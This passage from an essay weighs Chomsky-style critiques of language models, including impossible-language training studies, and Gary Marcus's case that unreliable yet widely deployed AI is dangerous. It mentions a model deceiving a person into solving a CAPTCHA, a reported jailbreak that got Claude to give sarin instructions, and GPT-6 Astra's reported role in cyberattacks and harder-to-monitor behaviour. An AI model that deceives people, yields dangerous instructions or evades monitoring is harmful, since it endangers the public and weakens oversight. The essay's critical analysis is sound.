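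Kodner and colleagues are unconvinced. They note that a hundred million words is roughly what a ten-year-old has heard, but English-speaking children use much of the grammar in question by age three or four. They also found shortcuts in BLiMP. In two thirds of its sentences on subject-verb agreement, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, a model could get every answer right by making the verb agree with the leftmost noun. They don't show that models use this shortcut, but its existence makes a high score on those sentences weaker evidence that a model knows the grammar.

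Kodner and colleagues add that no learner can master every conceivable language from a realistic amount of data. A network that learned from about as much language as a child receives would therefore need strong biases, and they ask what these would be if not a form of universal grammar. Piantadosi accepts that every learner has biases. For him, the question is whether they are specific to language and take the form Chomsky proposed.

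### Teaching networks impossible languages

Experiments with impossible languages can reveal some of a network's biases. Chomsky and colleagues cited a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell) and Jeffrey Bowers for their claim of "equal facility". In that study, recurrent networks, an older design, learned subject-verb agreement well even from unnatural material such as reversed sentences.

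Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, tested GPT-2, a small forerunner of ChatGPT. They altered every sentence in a collection of English text according to a rule and trained five models from scratch on each altered version. One version shuffled each sentence at random. Others used a fixed shuffle for each sentence length, shuffled tokens only within short stretches, or reversed all or part of the sentence. In the subtlest versions, the marking that distinguishes "cleans" from "clean" came four words or four tokens after the verb.

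They compared the models by perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about each next token in new text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. Random shuffles gave the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles, and normal English had the lowest. But reversed English came close to normal English, and moving the verb marking made very little difference. The English-like rule did have an advantage in a finer test, which measured how much probability the models assigned to the marking where it belonged. Kallini and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 learns best when words that help to predict each other are close together, as they tend to be in human languages.

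Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the experiment to 12 languages, using texts with matching content. In every language except Italian, the natural version had lower average perplexity than all its altered versions throughout training. But unaltered Russian, Turkish and Arabic had higher perplexity than English with its words shuffled in groups of three, so one cannot tell from perplexity alone which languages a human could learn.

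Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, found that GPT-2 did not generally learn natural languages more easily than altered ones. They applied six alterations to each of nine languages, and the natural version was easier to learn in 28 of 54 comparisons, about what chance would give. In seven of the nine languages, the natural version was no easier than one with fully reversed sentences. They divided text into tokens differently from Kallini and colleagues and used a different training schedule. They admit that such choices could have affected the results, but argue that a real advantage for natural languages should not depend so heavily on them.

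The results for reversal vary especially widely between studies. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026), GPT-2's prediction error on reversed sentences was up to 2.25 times its error on normal ones, though they trained only one model per condition. So reversal made almost no difference in one study, often helped or did no harm in another, and did a lot of harm in a third. All three used GPT-2, so the outcome probably depends heavily on the training set-up.

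Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, think the clear differences prove little because any learner would struggle with the languages involved. Random shuffles contain no word order to learn, and a separate shuffle for each sentence length amounts to many languages at once. Bowers and Mitchell give more weight to the finding that models learn some simple impossible languages almost as easily as English. That is a fair objection to anyone who thinks models share human biases, but it shows "equal facility" only for some impossible languages.

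The linguist Tim Hunter identified a separate flaw in the verb-marking test, which Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) summarise in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*. The English-like rule puts the marking right after the verb, while the impossible rule counts four words before placing it, so the rules differ in distance as well as in counting. Human languages often separate related words, but they do so with phrases rather than a fixed number of words. A fair test would compare the counting rule with a phrase-based rule that involves a similar distance.

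Leivada and colleagues also question the use of probabilities to measure grammar. They gave eight models sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water", along with versions that had altered endings. The ending "water cold" is ungrammatical, while "cold laptops" is grammatical but absurd. The models consistently assigned lower probabilities to the absurd endings than to the ungrammatical ones. This fits a complaint by Katzir and Danny Fox, cited by Ziv and colleagues, that models do not separate correct sentences from likely ones. But the result may show only that a sentence's overall probability mixes grammar with sense, in which case a model could still track both internally.

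The experiments that trained networks on impossible languages all used small networks, mostly GPT-2. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Makes It Possible*, used models with up to 14 billion parameters and concluded that large models come much closer to Chomsky's description. The table gives the extra perplexity of each altered version compared with its English-like counterpart.

| Alteration of English | GPT-2 (114 million parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion) | Qwen2.5 (14 billion) |
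|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 84% | 92% | 39% |
| Fixed shuffle for each sentence length | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Verb marking four words late | 33% | 13% | 1% |
| Every second token first, then the rest | 30% | 15% | 10% |
| Reversed from a random point onwards | 10% | 7% | 3% |

Size is probably only part of the explanation. Jia and colleagues fine-tuned large models already trained on English, so the models only had to learn how to unscramble it. Even the smallest Qwen model, with half a billion parameters, had a gap of just 22% for the fixed shuffles. To show that size matters as much as they say, Jia and colleagues would have to train large models on impossible languages from scratch.

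Evidence about people is scarcer still. *No Such Thing as a General Learner* (2024) describes an early experiment in which researchers taught Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages, an invented language called Epun that had "impossible" rules. *Language Re-generation* (2026) points out that he was only one person. Kallini and Potts (2025), in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, note that exposing children only to impossible languages would be deeply unethical. They propose using models instead, for instance by limiting a model's near-perfect memory for earlier words and checking whether its preferences become more human.

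The linguists most sympathetic to language models now claim less than Piantadosi did. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, a reply to 25 commentaries on an earlier article, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) say that models "do not replace linguistic theories". But they insist that a network trained on strings of words can learn the hierarchical structure that linguists describe, just as children learn grammar from streams of sound.

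### From linguistics to trust

Even if Chomsky is right that a language model could learn an impossible language as easily as English, the models people use were not trained on impossible languages. What a network could have learned from different data is little evidence of what it learned from its own. A tape recorder records a reversed sentence as faithfully as a normal one, and people don't trust its recordings less because of that. Chomsky and colleagues complain that machine learning systems can learn both that the earth is flat and that it is round, but people have also believed both.

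A weaker version of the argument is more plausible. A learner's biases determine how it generalises to cases its training data does not cover, so a model with unfamiliar biases may fail in ways its users do not expect. This is close to the best argument for Mitchell and Krakauer's view. But the biases in these experiments concern word order, and nobody has shown that a model with humanlike preferences about word order makes more predictable mistakes in medicine or law.

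Whether a model is a good theory of human language matters even less for trust. Kodner and colleagues compare models to aeroplanes, which reveal little about how birds fly. Passengers still rely on aeroplanes. And a perfect model of how people use language would reproduce their mistakes and lies.

The charge about explanation is more serious, because someone who knows why a thing happens can often work out what will happen when conditions change. But as a claim about what machine learning can never do, it has failed. Chomsky and colleagues said the models were unable to establish what could not be the case, which a mathematical proof does. In November 2026, as Williams reported, a language model helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis. Still, a right answer does not guarantee a right explanation. In Beger and colleagues' puzzles, o3 often produced the correct grid but gave the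 wrong rule for it, and a user who relied on that rule for the next puzzle could go wrong.

When a system gives advice or acts for someone, users depend on it to avoid harm as well as error, so morality matters for trust. But the Mars conversation is poor evidence that models cannot reason morally. Chomsky and colleagues themselves say that ChatGPT's programmers restricted what it could contribute to controversial discussions, so its refusal to take sides may reflect the company's policy more than the model's abilities. And a chatbot that pressed one opinion on millions of users would not obviously deserve more trust.

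When Watumull asked ChatGPT whether its moral indifference was immoral, it replied that the people who design, train and use it are responsible for keeping it in line with their moral principles. Chomsky and colleagues call this a "just following orders" defence. ChatGPT's reply also fairly describes their own example, Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which posted racist and misogynistic messages in 2016 after internet trolls fed it offensive material. Whether or not Tay understood those messages, its users had to rely on Microsoft to prevent them.

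## Gary Marcus on systems that are dangerous without understanding

Tay was a crude chatbot, but it still did harm. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who has criticised neural networks for over three decades, makes a similar point about language models. He thinks they understand very little, that this makes them unreliable, and that people are giving them too much power.

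### Mediocre AI

Marcus argued in a March 2023 newsletter essay, *AI risk ≠ AGI risk*, that AI systems can be dangerous even without understanding. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had just begun to worry publicly about disaster from AI, and Marcus had signed an open letter of concern. Some readers wondered whether Marcus now thought the models were close to AGI. He didn't, and still called them an "off-ramp" on the road to it.

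Marcus's worry was "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but widely deployed, both in the number of people using it and in its access to the rest of the world. One start-up, Adept, had just raised $350 million to let language models operate almost any software. Marcus wrote that in many ways "the critical variable is not intelligence but power", and that power often comes down to access. His example was a single idiot with the nuclear codes, who could destroy the world.

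Marcus also worried about criminals. OpenAI had observed a model trick a person into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. Europol, the European Union's police agency, had just warned that language models could help fraudsters write convincing messages on a larger scale and imitate particular people's writing. In the worst cases Marcus described, terrorists using such tools set off a nuclear war or spread a pathogen worse than covid-19. He said nobody knew how likely this was, only that the chance was above zero.

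### A queen that jumps over a knight

Marcus explained the unreliability most fully in June 2025, in *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He blames the lack of world models, and his standard for one is demanding. A video game meets it by keeping an explicit record of where each character is and updating it with every move. Even an ant tracks its position as it wanders, so it can walk straight home. Marcus says nobody can point to where a language model stores all its information about one person, or to the procedure that updates it. ChatGPT once called the American comedian Harry Shearer British, though his Wikipedia page gives his birthplace as Los Angeles.

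Chess is his main example. Language models play the opening well because they can imitate many recorded games. By the middle of a game there are billions of possible positions, and the models start making illegal moves. When Marcus asked ChatGPT whether a queen can jump over a knight, it correctly answered no and explained why. But in a game that a reader sent him, it tried to make that move. The French computer scientist Mathieu Acher got OpenAI's o3 to make illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another.

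These cases show that a model can state a rule and still break it. They are weaker evidence for Marcus's further claim that models never form world models of any kind. He allows one possible exception, a network trained on the board game Othello. The taxi network that learned from random wandering is now another possible exception, though both are small systems in simple worlds.

He then applies the point to safety. In the system prompt, a hidden set of instructions placed before every conversation, Claude's developers told it not to help anyone make chemical weapons. But the researcher Adam Gleave reported that a simple trick could make it produce pages of instructions for making sarin, a nerve gas. Marcus argues that this is because Claude cannot connect the words of its system prompt to a model of biology or of the conversation. His explanation is not very convincing, because a chemist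 who understands sarin perfectly might also be tricked into explaining how to make it. If Claude's instructions for making sarin were accurate, they were dangerous because of what it knew.

Put together, the two essays make this argument:

1. Language models lack stable world models that they can update.
2. They are therefore unreliable, in ways that are hard to foresee.
3. People have deployed them widely and connected them to other systems.
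4. Criminals can use them whether or not they are reliable.
5. So language models can do serious harm without being superintelligent.

### Replies to Hinton and Alexander

Hinton rejects the premise that these systems lack understanding. In a 2023 talk in Toronto, which Marcus transcribed in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*, Hinton said that Marcus denies that neural networks understand because he doesn't know how they work. Hinton argued that the networks cannot be pasting together text from the web, since they store numerical weights rather than text. He added that making things up is "exactly what people do" when they confabulate, filling gaps in memory with plausible details.

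Marcus replied that he had meant pasting as an analogy, and that networks do in effect memorise some of their training text. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the New York Times gave a hundred examples of ChatGPT reproducing long stretches of text. On confabulation, he argued that similar mistakes can have very different causes. ChatGPT once generated the claim that Marcus had a pet chicken called Henrietta. The error may have come from confusing him with Gary Oswalt, who illustrated the book *Henrietta Gets a Nest*. Marcus said he had never met a person who would make up such a thing, except as a joke.

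Marcus's example of Henrietta, the invented chicken, is a better reply to Hinton than the lawsuit over memorised passages. A student who knows some poems by heart may still understand them, so memorised passages are weak evidence about the rest of what a model does. But nobody would think to check for a mistake like Henrietta, and that matters for trust even if Hinton is right that people invent memories too.

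Piantadosi thinks the common comparison between language models and autocomplete, the phone feature that suggests the next word, is too shallow. Both predict text, but predicting the next line of an unpublished physics calculation may require doing the calculation, and the comparison omits everything a model has to work out to make its prediction.

The blogger Scott Alexander had a different complaint. In 2022 he described a cycle in which a company releases a model, Marcus finds simple tasks that it fails, a larger model does those tasks, and Marcus finds new ones. Alexander had retried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and a later version got four clearly right. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus accepted that the models were improving but said that they still lacked world models, which he saw as the underlying problem. His collaborator Ernest Davis noted that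 Alexander had retried only old failures, so his test could not show whether the new version had become worse at anything else. Davis asked GPT-3 when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again, and it answered that this would take nine months.

Alexander doubted that people have world models in the strict sense either. In Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, he suggested that they have "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to a tidy model when they work well. If so, a larger network might gradually come close to one too, without anyone adding a separate skill.

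Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting full access to GPT-4. The bet would have been too easy to win, because a determined questioner can find failures in almost anyone. Measuring how often and how badly a system fails in ordinary use would be more informative. Alexander's forecast about individual failures has done well, and by late 2026 models were solving research problems in mathematics and physics. The part of Marcus's reply that still holds is his claim that the remaining failures are hard to foresee.

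### Marcus in late 2026

Marcus has not softened his criticism. The Decoder's *Gary Marcus calls the belief in LLM understanding one of the most profound illusions* reports that he told the chess champion Garry Kasparov that people's belief that these systems understand is "one of the most profound illusions of our time". In December 2025 he said of language models that "you can't really align them", meaning that developers cannot make them reliably do what people intend. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* reports that he connected this with their lack of world models. Models make things up even when developers tell them not to.

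In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus responded on 10 September with *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans by 2030*. He does not believe machines are trying to take over or are superintelligent yet, though he expects superintelligence eventually. He had also never seen a convincing explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill everyone. In his view, a decade of such warnings has mostly made the AI companies richer, because investors put in more money each time.

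But he does expect catastrophes. The day before, in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), he had listed AI-made pathogens, wars fed by disinformation and hacks that destroy critical infrastructure. He said the problem with the machines was that they were "too unreliable", not "too smart".

Marcus called for a public boycott and for a pause on building, or at least deploying, "incorrigible AI", meaning AI that people cannot trust or align. The pause would last until companies could ensure reliability. He also said such systems should have no internet access. He wants federal regulation too, and in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026) he compared leaving safety to the AI companies with leaving it to cigarette makers. In the same piece, he praised the framework of Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who were pressing the Senate to vote on an AI bill, and called Senator Bernie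 Sanders's rival proposal overbearing.

On 29 September, however, President Trump announced an accord in which leading AI companies agreed to police themselves (PBS News, *Trump announces accord signed by top AI companies to 'self-police' development*, 2026). Marcus told PBS News that evening that this was not enough (*Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says*, 2026). The questions in PBS News Hour Classroom's *Should AI companies be allowed to 'self-regulate'?* (2026) indicate that he also discussed the need for independent evaluators. A week later he warned on Fox Business that AI would lead to deaths, and Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026) reported his view that self-policing leaves infrastructure vulnerable.

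In his post *Will Generative AI do more harm than good?* (24 October 2026), Marcus listed phishing, disinformation, fake pornography, surveillance and a wave of hacks that some people called "Black October". He thought it was now easy to argue that generative AI had been a "net detriment to society", though he noted that the effects on jobs had been smaller than some expected. He did not try to measure the harms, and he mentioned few benefits beyond help with coding.

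In November Marcus turned mainly to finance in *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), where he admitted that high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. He still found the systems poor at following instructions, and wrote that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a large Microsoft outage. Microsoft said AI was not the cause, the Associated Press reported that month in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*.

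### What the argument needs

Most of this argument would hold even if Hinton were right that language models understand. People can observe that models are unreliable without knowing why, and they can also observe that models are widely deployed and that criminals use them.

The claim about understanding matters more for predictions and remedies. If failures come from a missing world model, then more data and fine-tuning will not fix them, and developers need a different design. Marcus wants them to make determinism the central aim, because deterministic programs such as search engines and route planners follow instructions consistently. But determinism only means that the same input always gives the same output. Developers can make a language model nearly deterministic by having it always choose the most likely next piece of text, but it will then repeat its mistakes whenever it gets the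 same input. Marcus seems to need software whose behaviour engineers can specify in advance, which is much harder to build for open-ended tasks like conversation.

Marcus's point about criminals is the strongest part of his argument, and it holds whether or not models understand language. An unreliable model is useful for fraud long before it is fit for medicine, because a fraudster who sends 10,000 messages loses almost nothing if 9,900 of them fail, while a hospital cannot accept a wrong dose for one patient in a hundred.

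Misuse gets worse as models improve, because a model that writes better attack code lets a criminal do more damage. The danger of misuse therefore doesn't necessarily come from unreliability. Accidents on any given task should become rarer as models improve, but people may then check the models' work less and give them more to do, so the total number of accidents could still rise.

"Mediocre" is no longer the right word for systems that do this well. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus wrote that he would not entrust global infrastructure to an AI that can't do arithmetic, but arithmetic is hardly the reason to distrust GPT-6 Astra. He now says that language models are "often spectacularly correct" and at other times "bafflingly wrong". "Erratic" would describe that better and still express his concern about trusting them.

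The contrast between intelligence and power is also less clear than it was in 2023. The idiot with the nuclear codes is dangerous only because somebody gave him the codes, but a system that is good at finding security flaws can gain access that nobody gave it. Marcus writes that GPT-6 Astra seems to have been involved in cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and on others. He also points out that no search engine has ever hacked a website on its own. Search engines have had access to most of the web for decades but lacked the ability to hack it.

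### Where Hinton and Marcus part

Hinton fears AI because he thinks it is capable. In 2023, Marcus described Hinton's worry as people losing control of machines that improve themselves. Marcus agreed that control was the real issue and that future systems might be even harder to control. But their views point to different remedies, because Marcus expects an AI with good world models to be more trustworthy, while on Hinton's view a system that understands the world better is also more dangerous unless people get better at controlling it.

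Marcus's complaint about GPT-6 Astra falls between the two views. He wrote that OpenAI released the model even though it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, and so probably less safe. Understanding the world better will not make a system easier to control if people cannot see what it is doing.
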